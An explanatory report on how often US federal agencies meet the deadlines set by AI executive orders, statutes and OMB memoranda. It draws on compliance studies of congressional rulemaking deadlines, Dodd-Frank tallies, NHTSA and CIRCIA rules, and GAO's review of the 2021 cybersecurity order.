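# Do federal agencies carry out deadline-heavy AI directives?

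## What does it mean to give a federal agency a deadline?

Federal agencies are the departments, bureaus and commissions that carry out American law. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes pollution limits, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical guidelines, including some on AI. Agencies act largely on instructions, which can be statutes passed by Congress, executive orders (written instructions to the executive branch) signed by the president, or memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies and reviews their major rules. A directive is any of these that binds an agency, and many contain dates.

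American AI policy has relied heavily on directives with deadlines. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 150 separate requirements in the order. Of these, 72 percent had a due date, and 94 percent of those dates fell within a year. How much a deadline matters depends on who set it and what the agency has to produce by then.

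### Who sets the date

Congress can set firm or loose time limits for agencies. If it names no date, an agency with a duty to act must still do so "within a reasonable time" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions. Congress can also suggest a nonbinding time frame, as when it declared its "sense" that officials should process applications for immigration benefits within 180 days. A statutory deadline is stricter, because the agency "shall" act by a set date. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress gave the Coast Guard one year to issue standards for devices that monitor tank levels and pressure. The strictest form is the hammer provision, a consequence that follows automatically if the agency is late. A 1990 food-labeling law gave the agency 24 months to issue final rules, after which its proposed rules would become binding as they stood. These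 examples come from the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which also cites a count finding statutory deadlines behind only about 8 percent of rulemakings.

Congress has used ordinary deadlines for AI. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) lists four under the AI in Government Act of 2020. For instance, OMB had until October 2021 to issue a memorandum on buying AI and limiting its biases, and the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, had until July 2022 to create a job category for AI workers.

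A president can set a deadline much faster than Congress can, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. A valid executive order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one order through four presidents. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union; Bill Clinton reversed this in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Biden's successor has since revoked his AI order too. In 2023, Stanford HAI suggested that the AI order's short deadlines might reflect a push to get work done before a change of president.

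Outsiders generally cannot enforce a president's deadline in court. Clinton's *Executive Order #12866*, which governs how the White House reviews agencies' rules, states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Presidents routinely include the same clause in their orders, which leaves a missed deadline as a matter between the president and the agency.

OMB's deadlines usually fill in details of an order or a statute, and they can be extremely short. On April 17, 2025, OMB issued a memorandum on bringing independent regulatory agencies under White House review, which had not previously covered them. OMB told the agencies to start submitting planned actions by April 21, according to *OMB issues guidance for implementing executive order on agency accountability*, a summary by the law firm Orrick. A court sets a deadline only after someone has sued over a late action and won,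 and it can set the date of the decision but not its content.

Agencies also set dates for themselves, chiefly in the Unified Agenda, the twice-yearly federal list of planned rules, and these are the least binding deadlines of all. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* reports that in late 2025 agencies were missing the dates in the Trump administration's first agenda, which had itself come out late. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, nevertheless prefers self-set deadlines to ones set by Congress. Its *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978) argues that rulemakings have too many stages, and vary too much, for Congress to fix their length in advance, so agencies should mostly set their own limits and explain in status reports when they depart from them. Agencies do seem to know the work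 best, but an agency that sets its own date can also move it, and status reports only help if somebody reads them.

### What the agency has to produce

A report is the easiest thing to ask for. Staff write it, their superiors approve it, and the agency sends it to the president or to Congress, sometimes without publishing it. Guidance, which explains how an agency reads a law or intends to act, takes more care because people outside the agency will rely on it, but the agency can usually issue it without asking the public first. A technical standard or framework takes longer if the agency wants industry to agree with it. One example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, which companies may ignore. A directive may also call for a new office or post. A White House memorandum required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation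 of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* examines whether they did. An agency can name an officer in a day, but finding that officer a staff and a budget takes longer.

Rules are different because a final rule has the force of law. It can oblige a company to do something, which a report cannot. A proposed rule is only the published draft and obliges nobody. For an important rule the normal route, which lawyers call notice and comment, runs like this:

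1. The agency studies the problem and drafts a text. If the rule is likely to have an effect of $100 million a year or more, the agency also estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and of the main alternatives.
2. The draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews rules. OIRA looks only at "significant" rules, but these include any that raise novel legal or policy issues, as almost any AI rule would. OIRA has 90 days. The director of OMB can add 30 more, and the agency's head can ask for an extension too. The agency generally may not publish until OIRA finishes or its time runs out.
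3. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, giving its legal authority and the terms or subject of the proposed rule.
4. The public comments. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021); Clinton's 1993 order set 60 as the norm.
5. Staff read the comments and revise the text. On a contentious subject this is a large job. EPA once received more than 50,000 comments on regulating greenhouse gases.
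6. The revised rule goes back to OIRA for another 90 days, or 45 if OIRA has already reviewed the same information and nothing material has changed.
7. The agency publishes the final rule and sends it to Congress, which can pass a resolution rejecting it. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 if it is a "major" rule, roughly one with a very large economic effect.

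Two full OIRA reviews and a 60-day comment period take 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and read the comments. OIRA can finish early or waive its review, so 240 days is not a hard minimum. Still, an agency ordered to issue a significant final rule in 90 days has to skip part of the process.

Actual rules take much longer than this sum. Economically significant rules took an average of about two and a half years from their first listing in the agenda, and almost four at EPA, according to figures from the consumer group Public Citizen reported in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The average passed four years for rules that began with an advance notice, a call for views before any draft exists. The advance notice may cause the delay, or agencies may just use it for the hardest rules; the averages don't show which. The Congressional Research Service gives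 one to two years for rulemakings in general, large and small.

An agency can move faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, if it finds "good cause" to think that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies tend to cite impracticability when a statutory deadline is close, although a deadline alone does not amount to good cause. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies skipped the proposal stage for 128 of the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025. Fifty-five of these were responses to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years, the number ranged from two to ten a year, so this is a route for emergencies and special statutes more than a standard way to meet a deadline.

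In October 2025 OMB also sped up White House review of some rules. It set a presumptive limit of 28 days for reviewing deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules it regards as unlawful on their face, according to Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation Implications for Health Care*. Neither limit would help an agency impose a new safety duty on AI developers.

Short deadlines limit what a directive can sensibly ask for. Nearly a fifth of the dated requirements in Biden's order were due within 90 days. In that time, agencies can write a report or draft guidance, and at a stretch publish a proposed rule they had already begun. So if an order full of 90-day tasks has a high completion rate, that may be partly because its writers chose tasks that fit the deadline.

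### Tasks with a date and tasks without one

Even an order known for its deadlines contains many tasks without one. Lawrence and colleagues sorted every instruction in three AI directives into types, and Stanford HAI later applied the same types to the 2023 order. A time-boxed requirement, such as a report due within 90 days, has a specified date. An open-ended requirement names an action but no date for finishing it. An ongoing requirement has neither a date nor a concrete product. The agency must "prioritize" funding for something or "streamline" a process, and keep doing so.

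In the 2023 order, 42 of the 150 requirements had no deadline. In the section on safety, 90 percent of requirements had deadlines, compared with half in the sections on workers and on privacy.

Deadlines matter for measuring compliance as well as for managing agencies. A report due March 1 has either been issued by then or not, but an agency told to "consider" a policy has no date by which it visibly fails. Stanford HAI noted that, in earlier AI orders, outsiders could confirm completion of tasks with deadlines considerably more often than of other tasks. Deadline pressure may explain some of that gap, but some of it must come from the fact that tasks with deadlines tend to end in a document, which is easier to find than a changed priority.

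### Four tests of "carried out"

People who disagree about whether agencies carried out an order are often applying different tests to the same facts. Four are worth keeping apart.

The strictest test of a deadline is whether the agency issued the product on time. Under this test, a report that is one day late counts the same as one that never appears. A more forgiving test is whether the agency issued the product at all. This test also needs a cutoff date, because a rule that has not been issued after three months may be issued within three years.

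Another test is verification, or whether an outsider can confirm from public documents that the agency did the work. Lawrence and colleagues ran this test by hand. For the plans and lists of AI uses that agencies had to post, they checked the web address the agency was supposed to use, then searched the web, the agency's own site and a central government library. They put requirements they could not confirm as either done or not done in a separate category, and they resolved ambiguity in the agencies' favor. Their work later grew into a public line-by-line tracker of the 2023 order, which Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* describes. An agency can fail this test and still have done the work. In the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, President Donald Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities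 of AI models. That deadline fell on August 1, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Because the process is classified, agencies could meet the deadline and outsiders would still have only their word for it.

The last test is whether anyone used the product, such as a company that changed how it tests a model or a purchasing officer who put the guidance into a contract. This test comes closest to what the people who write AI directives presumably want, but it is the hardest to score because nobody keeps a list of who acted on a government document.

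The tests can give very different results for the same order. Suppose a president gives agencies ten tasks, all due in 90 days, and someone who knows all the facts scores them a year after the order is signed.

| Task | On time | Issued at all | Outsider can verify | Somebody used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to the president (day 85) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Guidance on buying AI (day 88) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
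| Guidelines for testing models (day 90) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Public list of the agency's AI uses (day 70) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| New AI office, never staffed (day 60) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Classified threat assessment (day 89) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Proposed reporting rule, then dropped (day 210) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Advice to hospitals (day 150) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Internal hiring plan (day 130) | no | yes | no | no |
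| Final rule on model security | no | no | no | no |
| Score | 60% | 90% | 60% | 30% |

The share of the order that agencies carried out depends on the test. They completed 90 percent of the tasks, but 60 percent were on time and 30 percent led to a change. Sixty percent were open to checking, but these were not all the same tasks as those finished on time. Only four products were both on time and open to checking, and only two passed all four tests.

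A real scorer working from public documents would find six products and would know that the final rule does not exist, because a final rule must be published to bind anyone. The scorer could not tell whether the confidential report, the threat assessment and the hiring plan were finished. The order is 60 percent complete if those three count as failures, and 86 percent complete, or six out of seven, if they are left out. Taking the agencies' word that the three were finished brings the figure back to 90 percent.

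## How often do agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets?

Agencies meet a little under half of the deadlines Congress sets for federal rules, by the usual estimate. That figure comes from *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, Atherley's 2015 study for the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Agencies met 47.4 percent of the 2,684 statutory deadlines it examined from 1995 to 2014. Sylvester's *Compelling Compliance* still relied on that study in 2024 to argue that courts should enforce deadlines strictly. Other estimates range from about 20 percent to almost 80 percent, largely because they measure different things.

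### Where the 47 percent comes from

Atherley used the Unified Agenda, where each entry states whether the rule has a legal deadline. Atherley searched for rules with statutory deadlines and kept only the latest entry for each rule, which left about 4,320 deadlines at 58 agencies. An agency met a deadline if it took the required step, normally publishing a proposed or final rule, on or before the due date. Atherley applied this test leniently, counting an interim final rule as a final one and, where an entry gave only a month, assuming that the agency had acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th.

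Compliance varied widely by year and agency. Agencies met more than 70 percent of the 188 deadlines due in 2000, but less than 35 percent of the 180 due in 2011. Among the ten agencies with the most deadlines, EPA and the Interior Department met over 60 percent, while Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met around 40 percent. The Commerce Department, which houses NIST, met between 52 and 66 percent in each presidential term from 1996 to 2012, though Atherley did not separate NIST's deadlines from the rest of the department's.

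About 790 of the 2,684 deadlines either recur, such as a duty to review a standard every few years, or limit how long an agency may take over a petition. Agencies met 50.6 percent of those and 46.0 percent of the direct mandates, in which Congress told an agency to take a specific action. A deadline in an AI statute would usually be a direct mandate, so 46 percent is the better figure to apply to AI deadlines, though the difference is small.

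A bigger problem is that Atherley had to leave out about 1,600 deadlines, or nearly two in five. Some entries lacked a date or did not make clear what the agency had to do, and others had a note that a lawsuit or Congress had excused the delay. The true rate could be anywhere from about 29 percent, if agencies met none of the omitted deadlines, to about 67 percent, if they met all of them, though neither extreme is likely. Leaving these deadlines out probably makes the agencies' record look better than it is, because a rule that was never issued has no completion date to record, and an excused delay still means a missed deadline.

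Atherley's method also scores each deadline only as met or missed, although some of the delays were very long. A 1992 law required new pipeline safety regulations by 1995, but the first public meeting on them took place in 2005, according to R Street Institute's *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*. Kosar (2015), in *Federal Agencies Missed 1,400 Regulatory Deadlines*, credits the Postal Regulatory Commission with finishing a new system for pricing mail well before its 18-month deadline. Atherley's method would give that substantial job the same single point as a rule finished on the last day.

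The study's conclusion puts the number of missed deadlines at "nearly 1,300", which contradicts its introduction. This looks like a mistake, because the number of deadlines *met* works out to about 1,272. Kosar, who worked at R Street, described the misses as covering ten years and amounting to nearly half of all deadlines, but the data cover twenty years and the misses are slightly more than half.

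### Why Public Citizen's figure is so much worse

*Obama Administration Fails to Issue Rules on Time* (2012), by the consumer group Public Citizen, examined 159 rules with congressional deadlines at 12 health, safety and consumer protection agencies. It reported that nearly 80 percent had missed their deadlines (78 percent, according to Atherley) and that more than half were still unfinished. The government expected one of the late rules, which would have improved the view behind cars, to prevent about 100 deaths a year.

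Much of the gap between the two studies comes from timing. Public Citizen's sample covers rules with deadlines in 2011. In Atherley's data, that year was among the worst of the period, with around two-thirds of deadlines missed. Two large laws from 2010, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on banking, had each created hundreds of requirements with tight deadlines. The choice of agencies may explain some of the rest. Public Citizen campaigns for stronger safeguards and picked the agencies that write them, so its sample was not meant to represent the whole government.

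So the 78 percent late rate fairly describes a bad year at agencies with protective missions. It may still be the more relevant figure for AI policy, because a directive that gives agencies dozens of deadlines at once puts them in a position more like 2011 than an average year.

### Dodd-Frank and the late rules that stopped counting as missed

Dodd-Frank is the best documented of these bursts, because the law firm Davis Polk published a running tally of the roughly 400 rules the act required. The firm's yearly figures run from its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) to its *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

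| Date of tally | Deadlines passed | Final rule issued | No final rule yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 221 | 85 (38.5%) | 136 (61.5%) |
| July 2013 | 279 | 107 (38.4%) | 172 (61.6%) |
| July 2014 | 280 | 153 (54.6%) | 127 (45.4%) |
| September 2014 | 280 | 165 (58.9%) | 115 (41.1%) |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 (77.5%) | 61 (22.5%) |

The agencies' punctuality did not double in four years, although Davis Polk's tallies make it look that way. The firm used "missed" for rules that were due but not final on the date of the tally. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) quotes this definition. A rule that came out three years late therefore moved from the missed column to the met column when the agency issued it.

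Davis Polk's tallies show that agencies met at most 39 percent of Dodd-Frank rulemaking deadlines on time. Its *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) counted 279 deadlines that had passed and found that agencies had met the requirements for 107 of them. Its *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) showed 46 more requirements met, but only one more deadline had passed, so at least 45 of the 46 were late. At most, then, 108 of 280 were on time, and the real share was lower if any of the first 107 were late, as some surely were.

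The measured compliance rate also depends on whether one counts rules or requirements. Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (September 2014) recorded two new final rules that together satisfied twelve requirements, which cut the share of deadlines missed from 45.4 to 41.1 percent in six weeks. A count of rules would have barely changed. The firm also revised its total of required rules from 398 to 390, which is presumably why it counted fewer passed deadlines in 2016 than in 2014.

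Agencies did fairly well at getting Dodd-Frank's rules out eventually. After six years they had finished more than three-quarters of the rules that were due, but they had not yet published a proposal for 32 of the others.

### Rules and reports at the highway safety agency

These counts cover only rules, but AI directives mostly call for reports and guidance. The clearest comparison of rules with reports comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars. Two transport laws, from 2012 and 2015, required NHTSA to write both, and GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) covers the agency's progress as of April 2022.

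NHTSA had finished 6 of the 22 rules. It had published proposals for another 7, started work on 6 more and not begun the remaining 3. All six finished rules were late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. The rule on seat belts in motor coaches was less than five months late, but NHTSA had started work on it in 2009, three years before Congress asked for it. A rule on electronic odometer records was nearly six years late.

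NHTSA delivered all 19 reports, but only two of the 17 that had deadlines were on time. A report on public awareness of drug-impaired driving was two months late, and one on alerting drivers to recalls was almost three and a half years late. NHTSA missed deadlines for reports about as often as it did for rules, but it still had not issued most of the rules six to ten years after Congress ordered them.

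This evidence covers only one agency and 17 deadlines, so it can't support broad conclusions. Some of the reports also required substantial research. For example, existing data were insufficient for a study of heavy-truck crashes, so staff and contractors had to gather details of individual crashes from local authorities. A 90-day report on how a department uses AI takes less work, and agencies may well deliver it on time more often.

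NHTSA's own tally looks much better than GAO's. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2024) counted 38 of 57 mandated rulemakings as complete in December 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. Eleven of the 57 came from a 2021 law. For the two older laws alone, the agency claimed 34 of 46, or 74 percent, while GAO had found 6 of 22, or 27 percent.

Part of the gap is progress between 2022 and 2024, but the agency also counted more than twice as many rulemakings as GAO did. GAO left out those that involved no substantive policy decision or made only a minor change, so most of the extra 24 were presumably small. Neither count is wrong, but the agency's figure alone would lead a reader to think it had done most of what Congress asked. In 2022, that was not true of the rules that involved hard choices.

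### A recent technology rule, still unfinished

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is probably the closest recent parallel to a requirement that AI developers report accidents. It will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements don't bind companies until CISA issues a final rule.

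Congress required CISA to publish a proposed rule on cyber incident reporting by March 15, 2024, and a final rule within 18 months of the proposal, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, a few weeks late, which pushed the deadline for the final rule back to October 2025.

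CISA missed that date too. By September 2025, before the date had passed, CISA had moved its target to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025). By July 2026, the target was September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and it was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). A full 90-day review would end on December 30.

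More than four and a half years after CIRCIA passed, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. A yes-or-no count would treat the law's two missed deadlines the same, although one was missed by a few weeks and the other by more than a year.

### How far to trust the Unified Agenda

Atherley's count depends on the rules and due dates that agencies chose to enter in the Unified Agenda. Nou and Stiglitz compared the Agenda with rules in the Federal Register from 1983 to 2014 and found that agencies substantially under-report their rulemaking. Rules that never entered the Agenda could not be in Atherley's sample, and it is unclear whether they tend to be quicker or slower than the rest.

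Agencies have an even worse record of meeting the dates they set for themselves in the Agenda. Groseclose (1994), in *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, checked seven editions from 1989 to 1992 for EPA's rules under the Clean Air Act. EPA missed 86 percent of its own forecast dates for proposed rules, by almost five months on average. In that sample, 44 percent of the rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and their forecasts slipped about as often as the others'. The sample is narrow and old, but it shows why we can't tell whether deadlines help from a compliance rate alone, without a comparison to similar rules that have no deadline.

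Repeating Atherley's count for later years would be harder. Agencies listed only 37 completed actions in the Fall 2024 edition of the Unified Agenda, compared with 431 to 787 in each of the previous seven editions, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The next edition listed 910, so agencies seem to have caught up. After a gap, a single edition then covered a whole year, for only the second time, according to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026).

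### Is there a count newer than 2014?

A rate of meeting deadlines is available for environmental reviews, although it is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to complete an environmental impact statement, the full study of a major project's effects on its surroundings, and one year for a shorter assessment. C3 News Magazine, citing the White House Council on Environmental Quality, reported that 39 percent of the statements completed since then had met the two-year limit.

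That figure is a poor measure of compliance with the two-year limit. CEQ (2025) published it in January 2025, about 19 months after the law passed, so any statement that had taken more than two years by then must have begun before the limit existed. The figure is useful as a baseline for how long these studies used to take, but it will be some years before anyone can tell whether the limit has shortened them.

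The same law also requires agencies to tell Congress each year which reviews were late and why, which is rare for a deadline. CEQ's *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* (2025) presents the first of these explanations, covering June 2023 to June 2025. The Coast Guard, for example, explains that it had almost finished an assessment, due in November 2024, of repairs to one of its stations when the project's design changed. But the report lists only missed deadlines, so it can't be used to calculate how often agencies meet them. CEQ also told agencies that they need not reply if they had missed nothing, so an agency that did not reply may have met every deadline or may have ignored the request.

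### What to expect for each kind of task

The evidence suggests that agencies meet roughly 20 to 50 percent of statutory deadlines for proposed and final rules. The rate is near the top of that range for an isolated mandate in an ordinary year, and has been well above it in some good years. It is near the bottom when one law sets many deadlines at once. In Atherley's data, agencies met nearly 80 percent of court-ordered deadlines for rules, but those rules came mostly from two agencies and a few environmental laws.

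Estimates of how many late rules are eventually issued depend heavily on who is counting and over what period. Agencies had issued 77.5 percent of Dodd-Frank rules after six years, while the highway agency had issued barely a quarter of its substantive rules after six to ten years.

The only direct figures here on reports to Congress come from the highway agency, which delivered 19 of 19 reports and met the deadline for 2 of 17. The sample is small, but a reasonable guess is that agencies almost always write these reports and often deliver them late. None of these studies gives a rate for guidance, voluntary technical standards or new offices, which make up much of what AI directives call for.

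## How often do agencies carry out a president's orders?

Most AI directives are executive orders, so agencies' record on statutory deadlines may not predict how they respond to these orders. Unlike Congress, presidents choose the people who run most agencies and can usually fire them. But there is less research on executive orders, and most of it measures whether agencies responded at all, not whether they responded on time.

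### Where the 2.5 percent figure comes from

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a career soldier, would sit in the president's chair giving orders and nothing would happen. Mayer (2001) opens *With the Stroke of a Pen*, a book on executive orders, with the remark. Kennedy (2014), in *"Do This! Do That!" and Nothing Will Happen*, tested the idea by tracing orders across ten agencies from 1989 to 2011. He counted an agency as responding if it published a final rule that cited the order as part of its legal authority.

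By that measure, the chance of a response to any single order was slightly under 2.5 percent, according to Kennedy's own summary of the study, *Executive orders are not always effective* (2014). The low figure mostly reflects what the study counted, rather than disobedience. Many orders set up temporary advisory committees, which need no rule. Kennedy also seems to have paired each order with each agency, since one of the variables is whether the order named the agency. If so, an order aimed at a single agency would add nine non-responses from agencies that nobody should have expected to respond.

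The chance rose to about 8.5 percent when the order named the agency, to about 35 percent when it asked for a formal rule, and to over 67 percent when it did both. The last figure is the relevant one for AI directives that tell a particular department to write a rule. It is generous, because a rule issued many years after the order would still count. Agencies eventually issued a larger share of the Dodd-Frank rules that were due, so Kennedy's figure is not evidence that presidents get more rules out of agencies than Congress does.

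Kennedy's method does not count the other tasks in a typical AI order, so an agency that delivered a report, testing guidelines and a new office, all on time, would score zero.

Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, applied a similar test to 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Agencies were more likely to respond when the instruction was specific and they had the capacity to carry it out. Whether the White House or the agencies had drafted the order made little difference on its own, but agencies whose structure shields them from presidential control responded less to orders that the White House had written without them.

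### Agencies draft many of the orders they receive

Agencies write many of the orders that presidents sign. Andrew Rudalevige, a political scientist, studied a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders that presidents issued from 1937 to 2004. In *By Executive Order* (2021), he found that departments and agencies did most of the drafting for around six in ten. Agencies outside the president's own office wrote between 44 and 49 percent almost entirely on their own, according to *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, a review of the book on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment.

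Agencies can also stop an order before the president issues it. Rudalevige found 237 orders that presidents never issued, and the most common reason, in 37.1 percent of cases, was dissent within the bureaucracy. In *By Quasi-Legislative Order*, another review on the Notice & Comment blog, the lawyer Adam White describes most orders as "the agencies' own priorities, spoken back to themselves with the president's signature."

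An agency that helps write an order can include work it has already started and object to work it can't do, so a high completion rate may partly show that the agency chose its own tasks. The agency also gets a head start. The median order in Rudalevige's sample took 33 days to issue and the mean was 76, so the staff responsible for a 90-day task may have known about it for a month or more before the 90 days began.

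Agencies may miss even the dates they helped to set, as EPA did with most of its own forecasts for Clean Air Act rules. Rudalevige's sample ends in 2004, so it may reveal little about how the White House put together the 2023 AI order. He concedes in his book's last chapter that "we don't know" whether agencies go on to implement orders as presidents expect, a point noted in a review by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

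### The cybersecurity order of 2021

The best available test case for deadline-heavy technology orders is Executive Order 14028, which Biden signed on May 12, 2021, after hackers had inserted malicious code into updates for SolarWinds software that federal agencies used widely. Its text, Federal Register's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), is much like later AI orders. It directs named officials to write definitions, guidelines and recommendations within 30, 45, 60 or 90 days.

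GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that agencies had fully completed 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight requirements, which involve directing or helping the rest of the government. They had partly completed five. The remaining one did not apply because it required OMB to consult any agency that wanted to depart from the government's standard procedures for handling cyber incidents, and no agency had asked to. Agencies had therefore fully completed 49 of the 54 applicable requirements, or 91 percent.

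The five unfinished requirements were these:

- OMB had not shown that it had put a cost analysis of the order's information-sharing recommendations into the annual budget.
- OMB had not shown that it had made sure agencies could afford endpoint detection, which monitors laptops, phones and servers for intruders.
- OMB had not shown the same for logging, the practice of keeping records of what happens on a network.
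- CISA had not issued a list of the kinds of software that count as "critical".
- CISA had not shown that it was acting on advice from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the order created to study major incidents, about how to run the board better.

NIST had finished all 11 of its requirements and CISA 28 of its 30. OMB, which is part of the president's office, had finished only 9 of the 12 that applied to it alone, and the three it had not finished all concerned money. OMB staff told GAO that they had discussed costs with agencies one by one and could not document so many conversations. They may well have done the work, but as of November 2024 OMB had still not given GAO any of the evidence it wanted. GAO had closed only one of its five recommendations, the one about the software list.

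GAO was fairly lenient in places. The order required the Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but the board began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. GAO recommended a SolarWinds review in its draft report. After the Department of Homeland Security objected, GAO decided that other federal reviews had covered the attack well enough and marked the requirement complete. GAO also gave OMB full credit for reporting on waivers from the software rules, although no agency had yet requested one. That case looks much like the requirement GAO had marked "not applicable". Scoring both more strictly would lower the total only slightly, to 47 out of 53, or 89 percent.

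### How late the finished work was

GAO did not measure timeliness. Every task with a deadline was due by May 2022, but GAO scored them as of March 2024. Readers can work out the delay for some tasks from the order's text and the dates of the products.

| Task | Due | Issued |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of critical software (NIST) | June 26, 2021 | June 25, 2021 |
| Security measures for critical software (NIST) | July 11, 2021 | July 8, 2021 |
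| List of critical software (CISA) | July 25, 2021 | Between April and November 2024 |
| Cloud security guidance (OMB) | August 10, 2021 | January 26, 2022 |
| Incident response playbook (CISA) | September 9, 2021 | November 2021 |
| Proposed contract rules on reporting incidents | About September 2021 | October 3, 2023 |

NIST delivered on time. It released the definition a day before the due date it had posted in *EO Section 4 Tasks and Timelines*, as JD Supra reported. Guidelines on how software vendors should test their code were also due on July 11, and NIST published them with the security measures. The other four products in the table were two months to about three years late. These products aren't a random sample of the order's tasks, so they can't give an on-time rate. But GAO counted both the cloud guidance and the playbook as complete, so a 91 percent completion rate can include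 long delays.

CISA's software list was a short document, but the agency did not finish it within the 30 days the order allowed from the date of NIST's definition. CISA, NIST and OMB made a preliminary list of categories, but a CISA official told GAO that the agency had extensive concerns about the data behind it and about how agencies and companies would interpret it. CISA then missed its own target of September 2023.

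### What the 49 out of 55 leaves out

GAO's count does not include the last row of the table. The order put duties on private companies mainly through government contracts, and the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council writes the rules for those contracts. CISA and other agencies had to recommend contract language within 45 to 60 days, and the council then had 60 to 90 days to publish proposals. GAO credited CISA for sending its recommendations but did not score the council, which published its proposal on incident reporting about two years late if the recommendations arrived on time. The proposal had not been finalized when GAO reported.

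GAO also left out the changes each agency had to make to its own systems, which were arguably the point of the order. Agencies had 180 days to adopt multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. GAO marked CISA's task complete because CISA had received the agencies' progress reports, regardless of how much progress they showed.

The gap is clearest in logging. OMB issued its logging policy in August 2021, and GAO marked that requirement complete. But GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), an audit of 23 civilian agencies, found that although they had become better at detecting and handling incidents, they "Have Not Met Event Logging Requirements", in the words of one heading. The 91 percent is therefore the rate at which three central agencies produced instructions for everyone else. An AI order that tells NIST to write guidelines and OMB to write a memorandum might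 well get a similar rate, which would be just as poor a measure of whether anyone followed them.

### Can a president get more out of agencies than Congress can?

Agencies have reason to carry out a president's orders, because the president can fire an agency head, promote a good one and have White House staff ask every month where a report is. The White House did something similar with the cybersecurity order. From March 2022 its Office of the National Cyber Director tracked every requirement and met with CISA, NIST and OMB at least monthly. But most of the deadlines had passed by then, so the tracking may have helped agencies finish without making them much more punctual.

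Kennedy's results partly support this argument. Agencies whose heads were further from the president's politics responded less often, which suggests that choosing the head matters. The politics of the agency as a whole made no noticeable difference. But agencies with a larger share of political appointees also responded less. Kennedy suggests that these agencies may have had less competent management, but did not test this. If that's right, a president who fills an agency with loyalists to speed up an order could slow it down.

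The Cato Institute's review is more pessimistic about presidents' control of agencies. It argues that civil servants openly resisted conservative policies during Trump's first term, and that Republican presidents may now find agencies harder to direct than Democrats do. Kennedy found conservative and liberal agencies equally responsive to presidents of either side, but that data ends in 2011, so it can't show whether agencies' responsiveness has changed since.

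Money is a bigger problem. The cybersecurity order was "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies had to carry it out with whatever Congress gave them. The information security chiefs of six agencies told GAO that uncertain funding was one of their hardest problems. One said the agency often had to choose between paying for compliance and paying to make its systems more resilient. Six officials can't speak for the whole government, but an AI order that gives a small agency a dozen new tasks and no new staff would create the same choice.

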